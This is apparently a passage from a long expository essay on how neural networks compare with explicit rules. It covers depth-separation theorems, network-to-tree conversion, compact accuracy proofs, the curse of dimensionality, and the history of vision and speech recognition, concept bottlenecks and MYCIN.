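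Published conferences are also tidier than ordinary practice. According to NDTV's *AI Diagnoses Rare Diseases Better Than Doctors, Major Study Finds*, a study in *Science* used 76 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital, and two doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing whether a person or OpenAI's o1-preview had made them. *OpenAI o1 model outperforms human doctors in ER diagnoses* (Shah, 2026) reports that at the first stage, when the least information was available, the model was exactly or nearly right in 67% of cases and the physicians in about 50 to 55%. Both the model and the physicians worked only from written records.

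Unlike a plain classifier, CaBot writes out an argument for its diagnosis, with citations that a doctor can look up. Five physicians read discussions by CaBot and by the original human experts without being told which was which, and identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials. Guessing would have given about 31, so they tended to mistake CaBot's writing for the human experts' and vice versa.

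They also rated CaBot's discussions higher for quality and justification. However, Buckley and colleagues had refined CaBot's instructions to make its text resemble an expert's, and a persuasive discussion does not show that the stated reasons produced the diagnosis. Every number in Quickscore's calculation contributes to its answer. With CaBot, a doctor can check each cited study but cannot tell whether the model would have reached the same diagnosis without it.

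## How large does a deep network become when it is written out as rules?

One could try to turn a network's weights into rules that refer only to the input, instead of relying on the reasons that a system such as CaBot writes out. For some functions, a few dozen steps in a deep network become more than half a million rules in a flat list. Much of this growth depends on what a single rule may contain and on whether rules can use each other's results.

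### Parity

Parity is the question of whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. A circuit can answer it for 20 bits with 19 two-input gates, each of which outputs 1 if its inputs differ. The first gate compares bits 1 and 2, the next compares that result with bit 3, and so on to bit 20.

A flat list of if-then rules that identifies every 20-bit string with an odd number of ones needs 524,288 entries. Each rule must specify all 20 bits, because flipping an omitted bit would change the answer while the rule still applied. Each rule therefore covers exactly one string, and half of the 2²⁰ possible strings have an odd number of ones. At fifty rules per page, the list fills more than 10,000 pages.

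With one layer of intermediate results, the list of rules for the parity of 20 bits shrinks to 72. If the bits are split into four groups of five, 16 rules decide whether each group has an odd number of ones. The four groups need 64 rules, and eight more combine their results. Longer strings need more levels to keep the list short. Johan Håstad showed in 1986 that circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates with any fixed number of levels cannot compute parity at polynomial size.

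The size also depends on what each step can do. Parity is hard for shallow rules that test bits separately, but easy for rules that can count. Eldan and Shamir (2015) point out in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* that a neural network with one hidden layer computes parity easily. For 20 bits, their formula uses 21 hidden units. The first switches on if the string has at least one 1, the second if it has at least two, and so on. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones, so seven ones give 1 and eight ones give 0.

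### The tent map

For some of these functions, counting does not help a shallow network. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) uses the tent map, which takes a number z between 0 and 1 and returns 2z if z is below one half and 2 − 2z otherwise. Its graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying the map twice gives two peaks, because the first application stretches each half of the interval over the whole interval. Each further application doubles the number of peaks. After twenty applications the graph has 524,288 peaks and 1,048,576 straight pieces.

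Telgarsky built the tent map from three ReLU units in two layers. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Twenty copies in a row need 60 units. In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit can add only one bend to the graph of the network's output, so the network needs at least as many units as the graph has bends.

| Applications of the tent map | Straight pieces | Units in the deep network | Units in one hidden layer |
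|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 15 | at least 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 30 | at least 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 60 | at least 1,048,575 |

Stacking layers multiplies the number of bends in a network's output, while widening a layer only adds to it. Telgarsky showed that as the input moves from 0 to 1, the output of a ReLU network with m units in l layers has at most 2(2m/l)ˡ stretches above or below one half. Sixty units in two layers allow at most 7,200 stretches, far fewer than the million needed for the twenty-fold tent map. The same units in 40 layers allow up to about 2 × 10¹⁹.

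### What the depth theorems prove

Telgarsky's theorem extends this from exact copies to approximations. For every whole number k, a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units can compute a tent map applied k³ + 4 times. Any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units differs from that function by at least 1/64, averaged over all inputs between 0 and 1. A constant output of one half would have an average error of 1/4, so the theorem rules out close approximations but not rough ones.

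For k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and a network with 20 layers needs more than a million units to approximate it. For k below 13, the bound of 2ᵏ units is smaller than the number of units in the deep network, so the theorem does not show that depth saves units.

The result is much stronger for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Telgarsky allowed each test to compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. For trees the limit is 2^(k³) nodes. With k = 3, the network has 62 layers and 93 units, but a tree with 134 million nodes still has an average error of at least 1/64.

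Eldan and Shamir proved that one additional layer can make an exponential difference to the width a network needs. Their function depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can square each of the d inputs, add the squares, and apply a function to the total. Its width is proportional to d^(19/4), which is polynomial but comes to about 3 billion for 100 inputs, before the constant factor. A network with one hidden layer and a width of at most c·e^(cd), where c is a fixed positive number, has an average squared error of at least c.

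The width must grow exponentially because each unit in a single hidden layer responds to changes in only one direction. A function that oscillates with distance varies in every direction at once, and in a space with many dimensions it takes exponentially many units to cover them all. The theorem holds for ReLU and the other common types of unit, with weights of any size. It applies to the error under one specially chosen distribution of inputs. It gives no value for c, so it shows how the required width grows with d but not the width needed for any particular d.

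### Turning a network into a decision tree

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network, meaning one whose layers run in a fixed order without loops, has an exactly equivalent decision tree. Each unit is either on, passing its sum along, or off, outputting zero. Once the on units are fixed, the whole network computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

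The tree settles this one unit at a time:

1. It asks whether the first unit in the first layer is on, by checking whether a weighted sum of the inputs is positive. It repeats this for the rest of the layer.
2. With the first layer settled, the sum that reaches each unit in the second layer is also a weighted sum of the original inputs. The tree can therefore ask about those units in the same way.
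3. After the last layer, each branch ends in the formula for its particular pattern of on and off units.

According to *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023), a network with n units converts to a tree of depth n. Such a tree can have up to 2ⁿ branches, which is about a million for 20 units and about 10³⁰ for 100. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) describes exponential growth as a drawback of its basic conversion and proposes a fix.

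Many of these branches can be impossible to reach. Suppose 100 units in one layer receive the same two input numbers. For each unit, a straight line across the plane separates the inputs that turn it on from those that turn it off, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions. If the conversion drops the impossible patterns, the tree needs at most 5,051 branches.

This limit no longer applies when a network has many layers. In the tent-map network, two of the three units in each copy are on for every input above zero. The third turns on when the current value exceeds one half, so each copy adds one test whose result depends on the input. All 2²⁰ combinations of results across the 20 copies occur, and each gives a different formula.

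Evaluating a single input takes only those twenty questions. The full tree is needed only to know what the network does on every input. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) lists as an advantage that each node of the tree uses a single weighting of the input, while a network's formula gains internal variables with every layer. Such a question is easy to read for a controller with two inputs, but for an image it can involve thousands of pixels, so even a single branch may be hard to read. The exact conversion does not cover transformers, the networks behind today's language models, because their attention step is not made of straight pieces.

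Trees that test one fact at a time are easier to read, but they can be large even for simple rules. Consider the rule "at least three of these five signs are present". A tree checks one sign after another and stops when it has found three present or three absent. This can happen in 20 ways, so the tree has 20 endings and 19 splits, and no order of questions makes it smaller. For "at least 11 of these 21 signs", the tree has 705,431 splits. A single unit in a network can apply either rule by counting the signs present and comparing the total with a threshold.

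### Shared and recomputed steps

The tree for the five signs is large because it repeats itself. If one of the first two signs is present and the other absent, it doesn't matter which is which, yet the tree has a separate branch for each case. If branches can merge, the procedure only has to track how many signs have been present and how many absent, so it needs nine questions instead of 19. For the 21 signs, it needs 121 instead of 705,431. Similarly, a tree that computes parity one bit at a time needs 1,048,575 tests for 20 bits, but 39 are enough if branches with the same parity so far can merge.

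The Fibonacci numbers show the same effect. Each is the sum of the previous two: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. If a program finds the fifth by calculating the fourth and third separately from scratch, it calculates the third number twice and the second three times. For the fortieth, this method makes 331,160,281 function calls. A program that applies the same rule but stores each result needs 39 additions. Trees of subquestions can grow for the same reason, when different people work out the same answer separately.

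In a deep network, every unit in a layer can use the same outputs from the layer before. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, used this sharing to train very large trees. They showed that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so 30 units can represent a tree with about a billion leaves. Thirty units have too few parameters to set every leaf independently, so the network can represent only trees whose branches have a lot in common.

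The tent-map network is even more repetitive. Telgarsky's construction has five distinct parameters when the input is a single number, however many layers it has. "Apply the tent map twenty times" is a complete and checkable description of what it computes. The function therefore has a short explicit rule if the rule can use intermediate values, but the description becomes exponentially long when every rule has to refer directly to the input.

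One can also write any network as a list with one line for each unit, stating the unit's weights and which earlier lines it uses. The list will be no longer than the network. The difficult part is finding a recognisable meaning for each intermediate value, as Lin and colleagues tried to do for Leela's components.

### Do trained networks compute functions like these?

The functions in the depth theorems are artificial, and training might never produce them. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) asked whether a deep network could learn the tent map. They turned it into a yes-or-no problem by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into 2ⁿ equal stripes and alternating the answer from one stripe to the next. A network with n layers can represent the answer exactly.

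Shallow networks are almost useless on this problem. When n = 400, a network of 20 layers, each a thousand units wide, has an advantage of less than 10⁻⁴⁸ over making no prediction, according to a formula that Malach and colleagues derived. They also proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, fails on such a problem even if the network is deep enough to represent the solution.

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces the average error. When the correct answers alternate this quickly, the effects of a small change on neighbouring stripes almost cancel. The gradient is so small that a computer would round it to zero, and after any polynomial number of steps the network is about as inaccurate as when it started.

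The proof requires exact gradients, averaged over all possible inputs, and a standard choice of starting weights. Malach and colleagues think it extends to training with added noise. The proof does not cover stochastic gradient descent, the version developers use, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. When it uses one example at a time, stochastic gradient descent can in principle imitate any efficient learning algorithm. The theorem also assumes smoother units than ReLU, and it doesn't cover Eldan and Shamir's functions, which shallow networks seem able to approximate roughly.

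Parity has a similar problem. When the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, no efficient algorithm that works from approximate averages over the data can find the subset. Malach and colleagues note that almost every algorithm studied in machine learning can run on such averages. A network with one hidden layer can represent the answer, so the difficulty is in learning it rather than in the size of the network.

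These results make it unlikely that ordinary training produces a network that no shallow network can approximate at all. They show much less about how large a shallow network must be to copy a deep one accurately. The theorem requires only that the shallow network do slightly better than chance, and such a network can still be far worse than the deep one. For instance, Ruoss and colleagues' two-layer chess network solved far fewer puzzles than their eight-layer network of the same size.

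It is very hard to prove that learnable functions need depth. In 2020, researchers knew of functions that separate two layers from three, in Eldan and Shamir's way of counting, but of none that separate three layers from any larger fixed number. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, explained part of the difficulty by showing how to rebuild a ReLU network so that most of its layers form a threshold circuit, a network whose units output only 0 or 1. If a function needed more than four layers, its threshold circuit would need extra depth too. Proving that such a function exists would therefore settle questions about threshold circuits that complexity theorists have been unable to answer for decades. For deeper networks, a family of standard proof techniques probably cannot work either.

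Telgarsky's function gets around this obstacle because it is extremely steep. When it is applied twenty times, moving the input by one millionth can change the output from 0 to nearly 1. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (Vardi, Reichman and colleagues, 2021) excludes such cases. It calls a function benign if its steepness grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs and a program can compute it in exponential time. Most judgments about images should meet the steepness condition, because a tiny change in pixels rarely changes what a picture shows.

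Vardi and colleagues found that proving even one benign function too hard for four-layer networks of polynomial size would also settle an open question, by showing that some problem in EXPTIME is beyond two-layer threshold circuits of polynomial size. No one has proved this, so every benign function may have a four-layer network of polynomial size, though few theorists expect it. They did prove that some gently varying functions are too hard for polynomial-size networks of any depth if the weights have limited precision. But the proof is a counting argument that doesn't identify any such function, and the functions it covers may be impossible to compute in exponential time.

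Enric Boix-Adserà's 2024 work on the theory of distillation, the replacement of a complicated model with a simpler one, gives conditions under which an algorithm can efficiently extract a small decision tree from a network. Such a tree must exist and match what the network computes, and the network's internal activity must represent the tree's intermediate conditions in a simple linear form. The result does not provide a smaller tree when every tree that matches the network is large.

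### Proving a small transformer's accuracy

A full set of rules is not always necessary, because a developer may only want a guarantee that a network is right on, say, 95% of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how much computation such a guarantee takes and whether understanding the network reduces that amount. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

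The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. To find a shorter one, Gross and colleagues examined how the networks work. A transformer's attention step gives each number in the sequence a weight and takes a weighted average of information from the numbers. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, whatever the last number in the sequence is. The network then mostly copies the number with the most weight.

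The first shortcut needs only part of this account. In the sequence 12, 50, 7, 31, the largest number is 50 and the last is 31. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this type gives the right answer whenever the other places contain only 50, 31 and either 12 or 7, it also gives the right answer on the original. This works because attention takes averages, and a mixture of distracting numbers cannot do more harm than the worst of them alone. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, assuming the least favourable order for each.

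Shorter proofs rely on the full account. They group together all numbers well below the largest and replace the network's table of attention scores with a simple pattern that depends only on the size of each number. They assume that whatever the pattern leaves out does as much damage as possible.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
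| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for tightening the sums | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking combinations of three took about four million times less computation than running every input and lost fewer than five percentage points. The advantage grows with the length of the sequence, because understanding the structure made the computation grow polynomially instead of exponentially. By Gross and colleagues' formulas, a fifth number would multiply the computation by about 80 for the brute-force proof and by about 1.6 for the shortcut.

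Cutting the proofs by another factor of 16, to 2²¹ operations, weakened the guarantee much more. The networks' accuracy had not changed, so the missing 30 percentage points measure what the explanation left out. Across the 151 networks, proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees when the attention scores were closer to the simple pattern.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a general test for any account of how a network works. Researchers turn the account into a program that computes a guaranteed level of performance, then judge the account by how tight the guarantee is and how little computation the program needs. The paper lists two later studies that used the method, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025).

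The networks in the original experiment are tiny, with a single layer and none of the ordinary hidden units that hold many of a large model's parameters. Gross and colleagues also found a problem that should get worse with size. The attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights, and replacing their product with a simple pattern caused only a small error. Replacing each table separately would have saved more computation, but the researchers then had to assume in the proof that the four small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

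The researchers knew of no way to show that the errors did not combine this way except to multiply the tables in full. They suspect that many networks have no short, understandable explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. They suggest, as one option, estimating the errors from their typical behavior, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

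## Why did hand-written rules for seeing and hearing fall behind learned ones?

In July 1966, MIT's artificial intelligence group assigned its summer workers to build a large part of a visual system. Seymour Papert's memo *The Summer Vision Project* (1966) divides the job among eleven people. One program would measure colour and texture at each point of a picture, and another would join similar points into regions. Others would trace each region's outline and divide it into straight and curved segments. A final program would name the object by matching the result against written descriptions.

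The goal for July was to handle non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. In August the group would move on to cigarette packs with writing on them, then tools and cups. The memo describes a cylinder as a smooth convex face next to a face with four edges: a line, a convex curve, a second line parallel to the first, and a concave curve.

That description works for a cylinder standing alone. If a brick hides one corner, the outline has different segments and the match fails. Suppose ten such disturbances, including shadows and printed labels, can each be present or absent. A programmer would then need 1,024 descriptions to cover every combination, but only ten rules if they found a way to handle each disturbance separately.

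The number of cases grows exponentially for any procedure that treats every combination of parts as a new case, whether a person writes the cases down or a program learns them. Hand-written rules fell behind mainly because people could not write good enough rules for the separate parts, while learning programs improved as recordings, photographs and computing power became available.

### The curse of dimensionality

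Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, ran into this growth in planning problems. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954), he considers decisions made in stages, such as how much a factory should produce each month. The classical method lists every sequence of decisions and picks the best. With ten options at each of twenty stages, it has to list 10²⁰ sequences.

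Bellman blamed this "price of excessive dimensionality" on "a demand for too much information". A planner needs to know only the best decision for the current state, however it came about. Bellman's method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last stage and stores the best result still obtainable from each state. With 100 possible states, a problem with twenty stages and ten options at each stage takes 20,000 steps.

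The number of states can itself grow exponentially with the number of variables. A table for d variables with ten steps each has 10ᵈ cells. Three variables with a hundred steps each fill a million cells, which was more than computers of the 1950s could hold in fast memory. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, looked for approximations to replace such tables. They wanted to trade computing time, "which is expensive, for additional memory capacity, which does not exist". Ellis (2024), in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, traces that phrase, Bellman's name for the problem, to the preface of a 1956 report.

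Images have far more variables than a factory plan. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 variables, one per pixel, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, or about 10²³⁶, which is too many for any table to list the right answer for each one.

Collecting examples and comparing new pictures with them also fails if the pictures are spread evenly over all the possibilities. By Ellis's formula, a cube containing half of such data must span 99.9% of the range of each of 784 variables. A cube containing only 1% must still span 99.4%, so even the examples nearest to a new picture are far from it.

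The size of a neural network can grow in the same way. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) reviews a simple proof that networks can approximate any continuous function. The proof divides the input space into cells with sides of length δ and uses on the order of (1/δ)ᵈ units, which is again 10ᵈ when δ = 0.1.

For some problems, mathematicians have proved that no method with fixed steps can avoid the curse. One example, from the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension*, is finding the average value of a function of d variables. If the function has k well-behaved derivatives, such a method needs on the order of ε^(−d/k) samples to guarantee an error below ε. Random sampling, as with the simulated patients in QMR-DT, can avoid the curse if a small chance of a bad answer is acceptable. Its expected error after n samples is at most 1/√n, regardless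 of d.

### Matching a new case to stored examples

Many learning programs of the 1990s and early 2000s were kernel machines. Such a program gives each stored example a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights with nearby examples counting most, and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005) examined how many examples such a program needs. If ten examples are enough for a given accuracy with one variable, the classical formula gives about 10^((4+d)/5) examples for the same accuracy with d variables, which is a thousand for 11 variables and ten billion for 46.

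How often the right answer changes also matters. Bengio and colleagues considered the common Gaussian kernel, where an example's influence falls off with distance in a bell curve. Along any straight line, the combined influence of k examples can change sign at most 2k times. The twenty-fold tent map from the depth theorems crosses one half 1,048,576 times between 0 and 1, so a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least 524,288 examples to reproduce the crossings.

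For parity on 20 bits, the machine needs at least 524,288 bell curves if each must be centred on a possible input, which is as many as there are rules in the flat if-then list for the same problem. If the centres can lie anywhere, 21 curves are enough. Bengio and colleagues argued that a learner biased towards functions with short programs could learn parity from few examples.

The huge number of possible images doesn't by itself mean that matching new images to stored ones will fail, because real images are not spread evenly. Bengio and colleagues note that when data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, only the dimensions of that surface matter. For example, a program that gives each new handwritten digit the label of the most similar of 60,000 stored ones is right about 95 to 97% of the time, even though 60,000 is a negligible share of the 10²³⁶ possible images.

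### Functions built from local parts

Another way to escape the curse is to break the function into pieces that each depend on only a few variables. *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a function of eight inputs. Four small functions each combine two neighbouring inputs, two more combine those results in pairs, and a seventh combines the last two. With ten steps per input, a table of the whole function needs 10⁸ cells, while tables for the seven small functions need 700 in total.

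Their theorems give the same comparison for networks. To approximate every smooth function of n inputs within ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units, where m is the number of derivatives the function has. A deep network whose layers follow the tree of pairs needs on the order of (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m). Its exponent doesn't depend on n because each part of the network approximates a function of only two variables. Small errors in the lower parts stay small because the functions above them are smooth. The table assumes ε = 0.1 and m = 1 and leaves out constant factors.

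| Inputs | One hidden layer | Deep network matching the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10⁸ | 700 |
| 64 | 10⁶⁴ | 6,300 |
| 1,024 | 10¹⁰²⁴ | 102,300 |

Convolutional networks, long the standard type for images, have this local structure. Each unit receives input from a small patch of the layer below, and units in higher layers combine neighbouring patches. These networks also use the same weights across the image, but Poggio and colleagues found that the exponential difference comes from locality.

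The middle column gives a bound for arbitrary smooth functions. Poggio and colleagues think it is natural to assume that shallow networks also need exponential size for functions built from local parts, but the proofs cover only particular examples, such as Telgarsky's.

The right-hand column applies to a very broad class of functions. Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito (2026) point out in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* that every function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into parts with few inputs. They also prove error bounds for networks that learn such functions from examples, and these bounds avoid the curse of dimensionality too. Finding the parts can still take a huge amount of computation, for example when the function is the parity of an unknown subset of bits.

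These theorems don't require the parts to be learned. Papert's plan also went from points to regions to outlines to objects, so it could in principle have avoided the curse in the same way. His group's problem was finding the right functions for each stage.

### Perception as a search problem

Computer scientists have also asked whether parts of vision are hard however good the rules are. One such problem is deciding whether a drawing made of straight lines could show solid objects with flat faces. Each line can be a convex edge, a concave edge, or the boundary of an object whose surface lies on one side of the line or the other. With these four possible labels, a drawing of thirty lines has 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations, but the corners rule out most of them. If exactly three faces meet at every corner, only 3 of the 64 combinations can occur where three lines meet in the shape of an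 arrow.

Lefteris Kirousis and Christos Papadimitriou proved in *The complexity of recognizing polyhedral scenes* (1988) that the problem is NP-complete even for such simple corners. David Waltz's earlier method, which repeatedly crosses out labels that conflict with those of neighbouring corners, had still run fast on most drawings.

Line drawings are easier to label when more is known about the scene. Kirousis and Papadimitriou gave a fast method for scenes in which every face is at right angles to one of three axes, as in most buildings. Parodi and Torre (1993), in *A Linear Complexity Procedure for Labelling Line Drawings of Polyhedral Scenes*, used vanishing points, where the images of parallel edges meet, to label a drawing in a number of steps proportional to its size. Photographs also contain shading, colour and texture, which line drawings leave out.

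In 1989, John Tsotsos studied visual search, the task of finding a target in an image. In his version, each pixel has one score for how much it differs from the target and another for how well it agrees. The program must decide whether some set of pixels has a total difference below one threshold and a total agreement above another. If the program doesn't use the target's shape, any set of pixels is a candidate, which means about 10²³⁶ sets for a 28 by 28 image. Tsotsos proved that the version without shape information is NP-complete. A program that uses the shape can try it once at each location, so its work grows in proportion to the size of the image. Tsotsos concluded that brains must use knowledge of the target to guide their search.

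Paul Kube replied in 1991 that the unguided problem is not both NP-complete and biologically plausible. The proof of NP-completeness relies on the knapsack problem, which is hard only when the numbers involved can be enormous. If the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 255, a program can use Bellman's dynamic programming instead of an exponential search. It goes through the pixels one at a time and stores the best total agreement for each possible total difference. In a 28 by 28 image the total difference is at most 199,920, so this takes about 157 million updates.

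### From phonetic rules to statistics

Early speech recognition programs relied heavily on what phoneticians knew. A typical rule told "b" from "p" by the delay between the lips opening and the voice starting, which in English is usually longer for "p". The boundary shifts with the speaker, the speed of speech and the neighbouring sounds, so each rule needs exceptions, and the exceptions interact.

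From the early 1970s, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM replaced many hand-written rules for recognizing speech with probabilities estimated from recordings. Given a sound signal A, the program looks for the sequence of words W that makes P(A | W) × P(W) as large as possible. The first factor is the probability that those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that someone would say them.

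For the first factor, the IBM group used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states that each produce a short stretch of sound. If three seconds of speech are cut into 300 slices, and each slice could be in any of 1,000 states, there are 10⁹⁰⁰ possible paths. But the chance of each state depends only on the one before it, so dynamic programming can find the best path in about 300 million steps.

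The second factor has the same problem with words. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10³⁷ sequences of ten words. IBM's programs treated each word as depending only on the two before it, which left 125 billion possible groups of three. Most of these groups never occurred in the available text, so the programmers had to estimate their probabilities from shorter groups.

This assumption is false as a theory of language, because a word can depend on something said many sentences earlier. But it made the task small enough to learn from data. The estimates improved with more recordings and text, while a phonetician's rule improved only when someone rewrote it.

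Hand-written systems could also use dynamic programming. Harpy, a 1976 Carnegie Mellon program, combined human knowledge of pronunciation and grammar in a single network of about 15,000 states and searched only the most promising paths through it. It recognised sentences from a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Harpy could cope with the number of possible sentences, but extending it to unrestricted speech would have required people to write far more grammar and pronunciation rules.

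The statistical programs still depended on people for their list of speech sounds, their pronunciation dictionaries and the measurements they took from the signal. In 2011, Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft used a deep network to score the sounds and cut the share of wrong words in telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. The older method and the new one had trained on the same 309 hours of speech. The older method needed about 2,000 hours, more than six times as much, to reach 18.6% on the same test.

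### ImageNet in 2012

By 2012, learning had also largely replaced hand-written rules in image recognition, but people still designed the features. A common feature counts the directions in which brightness changes around a point. A program calculated such features for each photograph and learned from examples how to weigh them.

In the ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. An answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among the program's first five guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network that learned its features from the pixels. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry with hand-designed features.

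The winning entry included networks trained on additional photographs, but an average of five networks trained without those photographs still had an error rate of 16.4%. Both methods could use the same examples, so learned features explain most of the gap.

Yann LeCun and colleagues had used a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues trained one on a new scale, with 60 million weights and five to six days of training on two graphics processors, and they expected faster processors and larger collections of images alone to improve the results. The number of possible images still grew exponentially with the number of pixels. Each input was a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which can take about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰ values, but 1.2 million examples were enough because photographs have so much structure in common.

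### Deciding through named concepts

Some researchers have since put explicit steps back into learned classifiers. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. A person can inspect and correct the concepts.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model under that name in 2020. They tested it on photographs of 200 bird species described by 112 yes-or-no concepts. A standard network identified the species correctly in about 82.5% of cases, compared with about 80% for a bottleneck model that learned concepts and species together. Training the two steps separately lowered accuracy to about 76%. A bottleneck model using ten concepts that radiologists consider performed as well as a standard network at grading arthritis in knee X-rays.

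*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that the loss of accuracy depends on the choice of concepts. If two gull species have the same answers to all 112 questions, no rule based on those answers can tell them apart. Developers can usually restore accuracy by adding units that let information bypass the concepts. But *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that the decision then no longer depends entirely on the stated concepts.

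*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) measured this effect on the same bird photographs by trying to reproduce each model's accuracy from its concept scores alone. The reconstruction was 3.61 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary bottleneck model. For a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, the gap was 7.23 points, and 15.31 in a harder test. The paper attributes the gaps to information from outside the concepts. But the reconstruction used only a weighted sum of the scores, so it may have missed some information they contain.

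*AnyBottle* (2026), a newer method, loses much less accuracy. It selects a small set of concepts without human labels and trains the model to imitate an ordinary network. It matched that network on most of six image collections and beat it on one collection of flowers. On dog breeds and skin lesions it came within two percentage points of the network's accuracy, although the network was weak on skin lesions.

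None of this requires an exponential number of rules. The 112 bird concepts can be combined in about 5 × 10³³ ways, but a weighted sum needs only 22,400 weights to score 200 species. The labour is in the concepts, because labelling all 112 in each of the 11,788 bird photographs takes 1.3 million answers. Models trained on pictures and text can now supply many of those answers.

A bottleneck model also makes only its last step explicit. A learned network still determines whether the bird in the photograph has a hooked bill, and nobody has written rules for that. A person can check the answer by looking at the bill.

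## What did expert systems and Cyc show about writing expert knowledge down?

Many skilled people can put part of their knowledge into words, though bird-watchers cannot say exactly how they see a hooked bill. *Advanced Information Systems* quotes a training manual for lime kiln operators. Under its rules, the operator should slow the kiln and cut the fuel when the burning zone is drastically too cold, but speed up the fan and add fuel when it is only slightly too cold. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which apply hundreds or thousands of rules like these to one kind of problem.

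Some expert systems matched specialists at narrow tasks, but their rules took years to collect. Cyc, the largest project of this kind, has used about 2,000 person-years without reaching its founder's goal. The labour of collecting knowledge seems to grow roughly in proportion to the amount collected, while the computation needed to combine the rules can grow exponentially with the length of the chain of reasoning.

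### How a rule-based program reaches a conclusion

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers began developing in 1972, advised doctors on serious bacterial infections. Its rule 50 has three conditions: the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut. If all three hold, MYCIN concludes with a certainty of 0.7 that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The experts who supplied the rules also chose the certainty values, which are not probabilities.

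MYCIN works backwards from the question it has to answer:

1. To identify the organism, it looks up every rule that draws a conclusion about the organism's identity, including rule 50.
2. To test rule 50's first condition, it looks up the rules about the type of infection. Suppose one of them concludes, with certainty 0.8, that the blood infection is primary if bacteria grew in a blood sample and doctors found no other infected site.
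3. No rule can settle whether bacteria grew in the sample, so MYCIN asks the doctor.
4. If the answers fit, it passes the results back up. A set of conditions is as certain as its least certain member, here 0.8, so the certainty of *Bacteroides* is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

If one rule supported *Bacteroides* with certainty 0.56 and another with certainty 0.4, MYCIN combined them into 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was trying to apply. A doctor could read a chain of these rules and dispute any step, but could not do the same with the million-term sums of QMR-DT.

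In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to rate treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them who had written each plan. The specialists rated MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. Each set of plans received 80 ratings, so MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

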